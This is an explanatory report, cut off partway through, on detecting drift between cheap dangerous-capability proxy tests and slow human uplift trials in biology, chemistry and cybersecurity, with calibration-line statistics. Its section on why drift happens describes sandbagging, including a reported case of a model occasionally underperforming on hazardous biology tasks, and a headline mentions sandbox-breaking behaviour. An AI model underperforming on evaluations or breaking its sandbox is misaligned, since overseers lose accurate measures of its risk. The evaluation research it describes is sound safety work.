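# Detecting drift in dangerous-capability proxies from sparse, periodically rerun uplift studies

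## What capability proxies and uplift studies measure, and what drift between them means

A capability proxy is a cheap, repeatable test that indirectly measures an AI model's potential to enable harm. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests on new models, mostly to learn whether they could help someone with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. One widely used proxy, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* credits the test to the non-profit SecureBio.

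The score on those questions matters only for what it suggests about uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's performance compared with a control group that has other resources, such as the internet. Measuring uplift requires a slow trial with human participants, so evaluators run the proxy often and the trial seldom. They trust the proxy as long as its scores and the trial results move together. Proxy drift is a lasting change in the relationship between the two. Industrial quality control and other fields have well-developed methods for detecting such changes, but nobody appears to have published work applying them to dangerous-capability proxies.

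### The inability argument

Proxies are mostly used in what safety researchers call an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. The developer starts with a risk model, which names an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might want to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are feasible to run and on which performance correlates with the capability of concern. For cyberattacks, these are puzzles in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. The developer then sets a threshold, ideally by observing how people of different skill levels do on the same puzzles. If the model stays below the threshold after serious efforts to get its best performance, the developer concludes that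 the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a more skilled attacker.

Stripped down, the reasoning is this:

- The model scores low on the proxy.
- Low scores on the proxy have gone with little uplift.
- Therefore the model gives people little uplift.

Running the test shows whether the score is low, but the claim that low scores go with little uplift is an empirical generalisation from particular models and particular people at a particular time. Goemans and colleagues treat it as one, asking for experiments or expert judgement to support it and conceding that a lack of reliable uplift data makes the whole argument less credible. An earlier framework, *Safety Cases* (2024), lists six premises for the standard inability argument. One is that the AI systems will stay incapable of the proxy tasks as the systems learn or as developers modify them. None is that the tasks will remain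 as good an indicator of dangerous capability as they were when the evaluators chose them.

That omission matters because the generalisation can stop being true. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant uplift among novices in a laboratory, although the models they used did well on biology tests. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with those models. It found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and had handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. The reassuring result therefore applies to mid-2025 models, and a later trial could well find more uplift.

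In biology, the simple version of the argument no longer works for the leading models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it adopted stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Proxies are still useful for such models. A developer can ask how much uplift has accompanied a given score, even a high one, and can use tests to argue that a model falls short of a more demanding threshold. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model cannot replace the world-leading specialists needed for a novel weapon, and calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for that judgement. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination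 in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with the conclusion but raised concerns that it relied on slow, subjective assessments from perhaps fewer than ten experts. Developers also continue to introduce new proxies. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing a computational-biology test as a useful proxy for open-ended scientific creativity.

### What each kind of study measures

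A proxy usually measures what a model can do alone, while uplift concerns what a person can do with the model's help, and the two can differ widely. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the Hindustan Times reports, recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, novices with a model's help scored 28%, and leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The novices' answers reflected only part of what the models could do.

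*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that uplift experiments test three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Uplift compares how people perform with the model to how they perform alone. The paper expresses it as a ratio, so a value of 2 means that access doubled performance, while other researchers subtract one success rate from the other. But the ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds, and the paper proposes treating that result as a warning flag.

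An anchor study is a costly, more realistic study against which evaluators check a proxy. It can be a human uplift trial or a structured exercise in which experts probe the model. Anchor studies do not all measure the same thing. The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) answered questions and did coding tasks at a computer, while those in the trial by Hong and colleagues handled equipment in a laboratory for eight weeks. A proxy could track uplift on one kind of task but not the other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues more generally that uplift is not well defined until researchers state a risk model that specifies the actor and their resources. An anchor study is also only an indirect measure of real-world harm, though a closer one than the proxy.

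An anchor result also doesn't always describe a single model. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch among models from three developers, and two of those developers released new models before the trial ended. It therefore makes sense to attach the result to a model generation, meaning a set of models released at about the same time and tested together in one anchor study.

### Residuals and the forms of drift

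A calibration line is the fitted relationship used to predict an anchor study's result from a proxy score. It can be drawn on a chart with proxy score on the horizontal axis and measured uplift on the vertical axis, where each anchor study adds one dot. In an invented example, three model generations score 30, 40 and 50 on a proxy, and anchor studies find uplifts of 2, 5 and 8 percentage points. The calibration line is then a straight line through all three dots, with uplift rising three percentage points for every ten points of proxy score.

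A fourth generation scores 60. The line predicts an uplift of 11 points, but the anchor study measures 18. The proxy residual is the anchor result minus the prediction, here +7. A single residual of that size does not establish drift, because results scatter around the line and the next one may fall back onto it. Drift means that the relationship has changed and stays changed. A proxy that never tracked the harm has a different fault. Anthropic plans to retire one automated test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, because it increasingly doubts that the results are meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work. That doubt could be correct even if the test has not changed since its first use.

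Drift can take three forms, which the table illustrates with invented numbers for the next three generations.

| Form of drift | Proxy scores | Predicted uplift | Measured uplift | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 60, 70, 80 | 11, 14, 17 | 18, 21, 24 | +7, +7, +7 |
| Changed slope | 60, 70, 80 | 11, 14, 17 | 14, 20, 26 | +3, +6, +9 |
| Saturation | 60, 61, 60 | 11, 11, 11 | 11, 15, 20 | 0, +4, +9 |

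If the drift is a constant offset, each new generation of models exceeds its predicted uplift by about the same amount, and adding seven points to each prediction corrects the proxy. If the slope has changed, each extra point of score brings more uplift than before. The error then grows as models improve, so a correction based on the first residual soon becomes too small.

Saturation is mainly a fault of the test, whose scores bunch together and stop separating models that differ in the uplift they give. Redrawing the line cannot fix this, because the scores no longer carry the information, so evaluators need a harder test. Scores can bunch well short of 100%. Anthropic reports Virology Capabilities Test results of 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59 for Mythos 5. On an older implementation of the same test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, which reverses their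 order, and Anthropic does not regard the deviations as meaningful. These models may be similar in ability, so the figures alone cannot prove saturation. But a test that ranks the models differently after a software update gives little evidence about which of them would help a novice more. Anthropic had already written in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests, leaving methods that involve more subjective judgement.

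Saturation and a changed slope can both make residuals grow in much the same way, and only the proxy scores show which has happened. An offset and a changed slope look alike after one anchor study, so distinguishing them requires at least two studies, on model generations with widely separated proxy scores.

Drift can also be sudden, as when a new tool makes existing models far more useful within a month, or gradual, as when users slowly learn what to ask. When anchor studies are six months apart, a steady climb over five of those months can't be distinguished from a jump.

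The sign of the residual matters most. A positive residual means more uplift than the proxy implied, which is dangerous because developers may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. A negative residual means less uplift than the proxy implied, so safeguards may needlessly block legitimate users, such as biologists. The laboratory trial had a negative residual, which was reassuring. According to an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the result surprised most of the specialists and skilled forecasters who had made predictions. Detecting drift takes at least two anchor studies, because one can show a gap between test scores and uplift but not whether the gap is changing.

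### Why drift is likely

Two familiar weaknesses of AI tests push residuals downwards. Training a model on material resembling the test can raise its score without making the model correspondingly more useful. Leaked questions have the same effect, because a model that met them during training can do well by memorising them (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). The calibration line would already account for a leak that inflated every past score by the same amount, so leaks distort predictions only when they are new or affect some models more than others.

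Other causes push residuals upwards. Tools and interfaces built around a model can make it more useful without changing its score on the original test, and METR notes in its essay that outside developers may need months to build them. Hong and colleagues also expect novices to get better at using models as they grow familiar with them; in their trial, 40% of the participants with model access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. If novices do improve, even an old model can come to give more uplift than it did at release, while its score stays the same.

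The remaining cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test for strategic reasons. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Milder versions now occur. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. A score that is too low makes the prediction too low, so the residual is positive.

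These causes can operate at once and cancel out. If leaked questions inflate the scores while users become more skilled, the residual may stay near zero even though both the test and its users have changed.

### False alarms, missed changes and uncertainty

Two runs of the same uplift trial, with the same models but different volunteers, will differ in their results because some groups include more people with steady hands. The hypothetical residual of +7 might therefore reflect drift or chance, and an evaluator needs a rule for when to act, such as raising an alarm at any residual above +10.

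Any such rule can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the rule flags a change although the relationship is the same, and a missed change occurs when the relationship has shifted but the rule does not flag it. Raising the threshold from +10 to +15 makes false alarms rarer but missed changes more common. To reduce both, the evaluator needs more participants or more studies.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. A study can have high power for a large effect and almost none for a small one. After their trial, Hong and colleagues used the low success rates they had observed to calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and 73% power to detect a tripling. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the models had doubled the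 odds, about two in three such trials would have failed to detect it.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. A 95% confidence interval is computed by a method that, over many repeated studies, captures the true value 95% of the time. In the laboratory trial, participants with model access completed the core tasks at 0.79 times the rate of those without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with model access cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. An inability argument needs something close to "no difference", which is a much stronger claim than "no significant difference".

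Vaccaro and colleagues argue that research on dangerous uplift should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The reasoning is sound for a single study of a single model, but meeting this standard requires many participants. The laboratory trial, with 153 participants, fell far short of it.

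### Many scores, few anchors

A developer can run a proxy such as a question set on every model it trains, but an anchor study with human participants takes months to plan, run and analyse. According to METR's essay, four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way. The essay proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the tests that developers run in between. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Money is not the main obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions.

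Developers' practice reflects the mismatch. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it judges that the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the trials on an earlier snapshot of the model because they took too long for the final one. It then relied on proxies, in the form of automated tests, to show that the two snapshots had comparable capabilities and that the trial results were therefore relevant to the final model.

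With two anchor studies a year, an evaluator has four new residuals after two years, and the uncertainty in each may be larger than the drift the evaluator is trying to detect. The evaluator may have collected dozens of proxy scores in the same period, but can calculate a residual only when there is an anchor study to compare a score with.

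## The uplift studies run so far and how often they have been repeated

Researchers have run most published uplift studies only once. Anthropic has come closest to repeating one, by running similar trials with successive models, but it changed the tasks, the time allowed and the participants.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no training in laboratory techniques. They were given objectives without instructions and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

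The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing three linked tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal.

Other results from the same trial favoured the models. In cell culture alone, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Model users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated a typical uplift of about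 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A single trial can give an uplift slightly below 1 or one of about 1.4, depending on which outcome the evaluator uses. An evaluator checking a proxy against this trial should pick the outcome before looking at the proxy score, since otherwise they could easily pick the one that matches the proxy.

A second study of novices reached a very different result with models of about the same age. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Expert scores were available for four of the eight task sets, and novices with models outscored the experts on three of them.

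Both results can be right because the tasks were so different, but the computer-based study is a weaker check on a proxy than its large effect suggests. Its tasks came from existing benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Testing people on a proxy's own questions can show how much of a model's ability carries over to its users, but not whether the proxy score predicts success at other tasks.

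Some tasks also had few participants. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice work over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one long coding task each.

### Studies of attack planning

Earlier studies mostly asked people to write plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, published in 2024 by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. RAND assigned 15 small teams playing attackers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model, and found no significant difference in how viable their biological attack plans were. The models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI also published a study of GPT-4 in 2024, and Hong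 and colleagues class both studies as tests of text-based planning and information retrieval. The 2025 trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory took place in a real laboratory but had only ten participants. None of these three studies appears to have a published repeat with later models.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, later ran their own, much larger planning study. They tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Each participant planned on behalf of a fictional attacker with a fixed budget. The 67 experts who graded the plans did not know which ones had involved a model.

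Every domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group planned with ordinary internet search and another with the model. The third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This design measures a model's value for writing a plan separately from its value for improving one.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a difference was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Yet the experts rated between 19% (biological) and 69% (chemical) of the model-assisted plans in each domain as containing expert-level instruction. In at least one domain, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans. A monitor who needs one uplift figure per domain would have to decide whether help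 with new plans or help with revised ones matters more.

Amazon then added safeguards, retested the model with the same criteria and found that it no longer exceeded them. This partly counts as a repeat, but the paper doesn't report the scores. The retest also measured the effect of safeguards on one model, whereas detecting drift requires comparing that model with the next generation.

### Anthropic's trials

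Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, and several of these cards report human trials. The first trials concerned the acquisition of biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the one for Claude 4, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another had a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined in July 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift* mentions a similar trial for Claude 3.7 and notes that the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to adopt stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

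Anthropic also ran trials with more highly trained participants. The table lists the main trials, along with Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) scores from the February to September 2026 cards.

| Model and release | Participants with the model | Task | Control | Outcome | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Feb 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol | Internet only | 9.57 critical failures; 1.32 times control score | – |
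| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol | Internet only | 8.36 critical failures; 1.82 times control score | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 10 PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol | 11, internet only | 5.8 critical failures, later given as 5.6; 1.97 times control score | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 10 PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol | 6, internet only | 6.6 critical failures | 0.48 |
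| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Molecular biology PhDs (20 including control) | Novel biological workflows | Internet only | About twice the control score | 0.48 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 12 PhD-level biologists | Virology protocol | Same 6 as for Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical failures | 0.57 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | 10 PhD-level biologists | Catastrophic scenario | None | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | 0.57 |
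| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 teams of three | Catastrophic scenario | None | No plan free of critical gaps | 0.56 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 7 PhD chemists | Novel chemical agent | 3, internet only | Significant uplift, no figure | 0.56 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | Protecting a crop from disease | None | 2 of 3 generalist teams beat all specialist teams | 0.56 |
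| Claude Mythos 5.1, Sept 2026 | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | Protecting a crop from disease | None | Specialist teams slightly ahead | 0.58 (updated test) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Nov 2026 | 16 in each of two scenarios | Bacteriophages; rare earths | None | Work worth 15 days without the model | – |

### The virology protocol trial

The virology protocol trial is the longest series. Participants with biology PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, write a complete protocol for producing a difficult but already published virus. Graders score the protocol against a 96-point rubric. They also count critical failures, which are mistakes at any of 18 points where an error would make the whole procedure fail.

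In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 5.6 failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the models' help to participants got worse and then much better, but the earlier cards make this trend less clear.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it reported an average of 5.8 critical failures and a score of 0.668 out of 1. Three months later, the Opus 4.6 card gave 5.6 failures and a score of 0.61 for the same model, and its account of the trial did not explain the difference. Rounding cannot account for the change, since the failure count improved slightly while the score became noticeably worse. Regrading the protocols could have produced it. A monitor who copied the figures from each card as it appeared would have a different series from one who took them all from the latest card.

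The time limits changed too. The Opus 4 groups had two days, the Opus 4.5 groups four, and the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups three. Each participant in the three later groups could work for up to 16 hours in total, so the extra day for Opus 4.5 did not add working hours. Anthropic warns that these conditions may explain some of the differences between models.

In Anthropic's uplift trials, the average score of people with the model rose from 0.498 with Opus 4 to 0.668 with Opus 4.5, an increase of about a third. But people without the model also did better in the later trial. Dividing each score by the uplift ratio Anthropic reports implies that the control group's score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. The ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. Anthropic has since revised the Opus 4.5 score to 0.61. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 1.8, and the improvement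 over Opus 4 would disappear.

A similar calculation narrows the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, hugobowne's online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports a mean score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.52 for participants using Opus 4.6, about 1.9 times as high. By this ratio, the two models gave almost the same uplift, although critical failures went up by a full point.

The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is the best controlled in the series, since both groups had the same rubric and time limit and Anthropic compared both with one control group. The models may still have differed in their safeguards. Anthropic describes the trial's version of Mythos Preview as "helpful-only", meaning that it lacked the usual safeguards against harmful requests, but does not describe Opus 4.6 this way. If Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help, some of the drop in average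 critical failures from 6.6 to 4.3 came from removing refusals. The best protocol written with each model had two critical failures, so Mythos Preview improved the average but not the best result.

Anthropic also changed its warning threshold. For Opus 4.5, it decided in advance that more than a twofold uplift, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. The uplift of 1.97 fell just short. For Opus 4.6, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the failure limit to 1.8, reasoning that even a few critical failures would stop someone from carrying out the protocol. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have crossed the old limit but is well above the new one. The change does not break the series, because the failure count still means the same thing. But someone who read only the verdicts would see three models on the safe side of the threshold and miss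 the improvement.

The proxy scores accompanying these results did not all move in the same direction. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the VCT score barely changed, from 0.477 to 0.483. The score on a set of creative-biology questions rose from 0.524 to 0.603, and the score on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks fell from 0.845 to 0.79. People made more critical failures with Opus 4.6, so the long virology task appears to have tracked the trial best. But with ten participants per model and a different time limit, this match is a poor reason to prefer that task.

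Mythos 5 later scored 0.77 on the same long task, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, and does not regard it as evidence that the model is less capable.

### What came after April 2026

The June and September 2026 cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not include the virology protocol trial. Anthropic had meanwhile given more prominence to other trials, which are harder to join into a series.

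In one uplift study, participants try to construct a credible scenario for a biological catastrophe. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists worked individually, and graders judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps. Neither round had a control group. Since a team with three kinds of expertise should do better than one biologist, the two rounds cannot show how much of any improvement came from the model.

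The other is a tabletop exercise in which biologists paired with AI experts have 16 hours to solve a research problem with a beneficial purpose. In the first version, participants devised ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The exercise compared specialists in plant disease with other biologists, and both groups had the model. If the model can substitute for rare expertise, the specialists should do no better than the others.

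With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a repeat on the same problem with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. With only five or six teams per study, one unusually good biologist can reverse the order, so these results do not establish that Mythos 5.1 is worse at replacing specialists.

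The problems changed for Mythos 5.2, whose card the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Graders of the Mythos 5 exercise had estimated 72.5 days. The change of task is a more likely explanation for these differences than a collapse in AI assistance over the summer followed by a partial recovery.

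Frontier Design Group ran the exercises for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the group among the outside testers of Mythos 5.2. Using the same organisation helps, but does not make up for changing the problem.

### Expert red-teaming as an anchor

In a structured red-team exercise, experts work with a model through the stages of a weapons programme and judge how much it helps. These exercises are quicker than trials and can cover subjects that would be unethical to test in a trial. Anthropic now regularly uses them in its assessments, so at first glance they look promising as a source of anchor results.

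Many of the studies yield no number, so a monitor cannot calculate how far their results differ from a prediction. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had one biosecurity expert question the model over two days and write a detailed report. For Opus 4.6, it engaged more than a dozen experts and described their findings in prose. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both models for about a week each, and the system cards describe what it examined but give no scores. Such findings can still be informative. For example, the expert who tested Opus 4.5 reported that the model, unlike its predecessors, produced some creative ideas that were credible.

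In Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, experts rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it resembles a knowledgeable specialist. A separate scale from 0 to 3 covers the feasibility of the resulting plan.

The median uplift rating for Mythos Preview was 2 in April, and biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 the same median rating in September. Between those ratings, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was significantly more capable than Mythos Preview, and reviewers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated. The scale is probably too coarse to show such gains, because everything between "saves time" and "replaces a specialist" falls on the same step or two adjacent ones.

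The ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. When chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1, two placed it at the level of a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0. The experts rate scenarios they developed with the model, so a more ambitious expert may produce a less feasible plan and mark the model down for it. The assessment has no comparison group working without the model, and specialists' standards for impressive help may well rise as models improve.

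Ratings are more useful when the same people have tested both models, since each expert's strictness applies to both. Biology reviewers who had assessed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower. Two experts who had tested Opus 4.6 raised their feasibility scores for the same scenario when they tried Mythos Preview. Each comparison covers only two neighbouring models, and Anthropic reports the second for just two people.

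### Cybersecurity and AI research

Cybersecurity appears to have no published series of repeated human uplift trials. Developers instead test what models can do alone. Help Net Security reports that in one test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. These tests are proxies for uplift, with no repeated uplift study to check them against.

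Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has something closer to a repeated study. Its engineers have used successive Claude models throughout 2026 to find vulnerabilities, and one of them reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. These results come from real work, but there was no comparison group working without the model. Each campaign also removes the easier bugs and leaves fewer and subtler ones, so a model that found as many bugs as its predecessor would have improved.

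Anthropic also treats AI research as a potentially dangerous capability, and it has asked its own staff how much more productive its models make them. The average estimated gain was 220% with Opus 4.5 (18 respondents) and 152% with Opus 4.6 (16 respondents), while the median was 100% both times. The average probably fell because Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles in the Opus 4.6 survey, whereas previous surveys had concentrated on heavy users. With so few respondents, a few high estimates can change the average substantially.

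### What the studies cost

The laboratory trial's $1.9 million works out at about $12,400 per participant. Creating a benchmark can cost more than the trial, as LAB-Bench did, or much less, as with another biology benchmark estimated at $0.4 million. But running an existing benchmark on another model costs little, whereas a new trial needs new participants because the old ones have already learned the tasks. Running the laboratory trial twice a year, as METR's essay suggests, would cost about $3.8 million annually at the same price.

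Planning studies avoid laboratory costs but need many expert graders. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527 participants. They wrote about 700 plans, because participants in one group per domain wrote two each. Gupta and colleagues had each plan graded four to six times, which required at least 2,800 expert assessments for one model.

Anthropic's trials are far smaller, which helps explain why it could run so many. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview in the virology protocol trial worked at most 192 hours in total, while the participants in the laboratory trial had nearly 24,000 hours available. The result of a small trial is also more likely to depend on who happened to take part.

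### How many comparable points there are

The virology protocol trial has produced five data points, for models released between February 2025 and April 2026. Only two, those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, come from groups that had the same time limit and were compared with the same control group. The tabletop exercise has been run four times, but the first two rounds used the crop problem, and the estimates of working days for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 form a separate pair. The weapons-acquisition and catastrophic-scenario trials have had two rounds each. Amazon's study has one round with published scores, and the other controlled studies have had one round each.

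The five virology points yield only three pairs with a proxy, because the 2026 cards give VCT scores for only the last three models: 0.477 with 5.6 critical failures, 0.483 with 6.6, and 0.57 with 4.3. The first two scores are nearly identical, so the longest series available covers only two distinct levels of the proxy. Over roughly the same period, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published VCT scores for nine models.

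## Predicting uplift from a proxy and measuring the prediction error

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would fit a regression to earlier uplift studies, use it to estimate the uplift of each minor new version, and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a threshold. They give the form of the regression but do not fit it to any data. So few published results can be matched to a proxy score that, for now, a full worked example has to use invented numbers.

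### Choosing the scales

A calibration line needs all its anchor results in the same unit. Percentage points are easy to read, but uplift measured in them depends heavily on how hard the task is. If a model doubles everyone's odds of success, the success rate rises from 50% to 67% on a moderate task and only from 5% to 9.5% on a hard one. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with the model by the odds without it, is 2 in both cases. Its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is zero when there is no uplift, and doubling and halving the odds move it equally far in opposite directions (+0.69 and -0.69).

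In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the odds of completing the core tasks were 4/73 with models and 5/71 without, giving an odds ratio of 0.78 and a log odds ratio of -0.25. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of 1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71, or 0.69. For cell culture, where 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without, the log odds ratio is 0.58 with a standard error of 0.34. This estimate is about twice as precise, with the same volunteers, because far more of them succeeded. An anchor study is most informative when about half the participants complete the task.

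Like the uplift ratio, the log odds ratio becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. To avoid this, statisticians usually add one half to each of the four counts. If 3 of 20 people succeed with the model and none of 20 succeed without it, this gives a log odds ratio of 2.1 with a standard error of 1.5, which is usable but very uncertain. For anchor studies that award points instead of recording success or failure, a common approximation of the log odds ratio is 1.81 times the difference in mean scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

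The proxy score also needs a new scale, because a percentage stops at 100 while a model's ability can keep growing. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, because the second change halves the errors. The logit scale assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Kearns lists errors in the answer key among the faults of benchmarks, and if 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. Differences between scores near the top may then reflect errors in the key more than differences in ability.

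### Fitting the line and making a prediction

Suppose evaluators have run four anchor studies, on model generations A to D, and have just finished a fifth. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Generation | Proxy score | Logit | Measured log odds ratio | Predicted by the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | -0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | -0.1 |
| B | 40% | -0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | 50% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | -0.3 |
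| D | 60% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| E (new) | 69% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | +0.6 |

The calibration line is the straight line that makes the sum of the squared residuals for A to D as small as possible. Here it is:

predicted log odds ratio = 0.6 + 0.5 × logit of the proxy score

For generation E, the line predicts a log odds ratio of 1.0, so the model should multiply the odds of success by 2.7. The study finds a log odds ratio of 1.6, which multiplies the odds by 5.0, so the proxy residual is +0.6.

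The evaluators must leave generation E out of the fit, because including it would raise the slope from 0.5 to 0.8 and shrink the residual from 0.6 to 0.24. Suppose the next generation has a logit of 1.2 and again gives 0.6 more uplift than the original line predicts. It would lie only 0.12 above the refitted line, so a lasting shift would be hard to detect.

### Dividing by the full prediction error

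A residual of 0.6 could be large or small, depending on how far results normally fall from their predictions. Three sources of error contribute to that distance, each given here as a variance, the square of a standard error.

Sampling noise comes from the particular people who took part in the new study. The invented example gives it a variance of 0.06, which is optimistic. A variance that low requires about 133 people per group even when half of them succeed, and the laboratory trial had about 77 per group.

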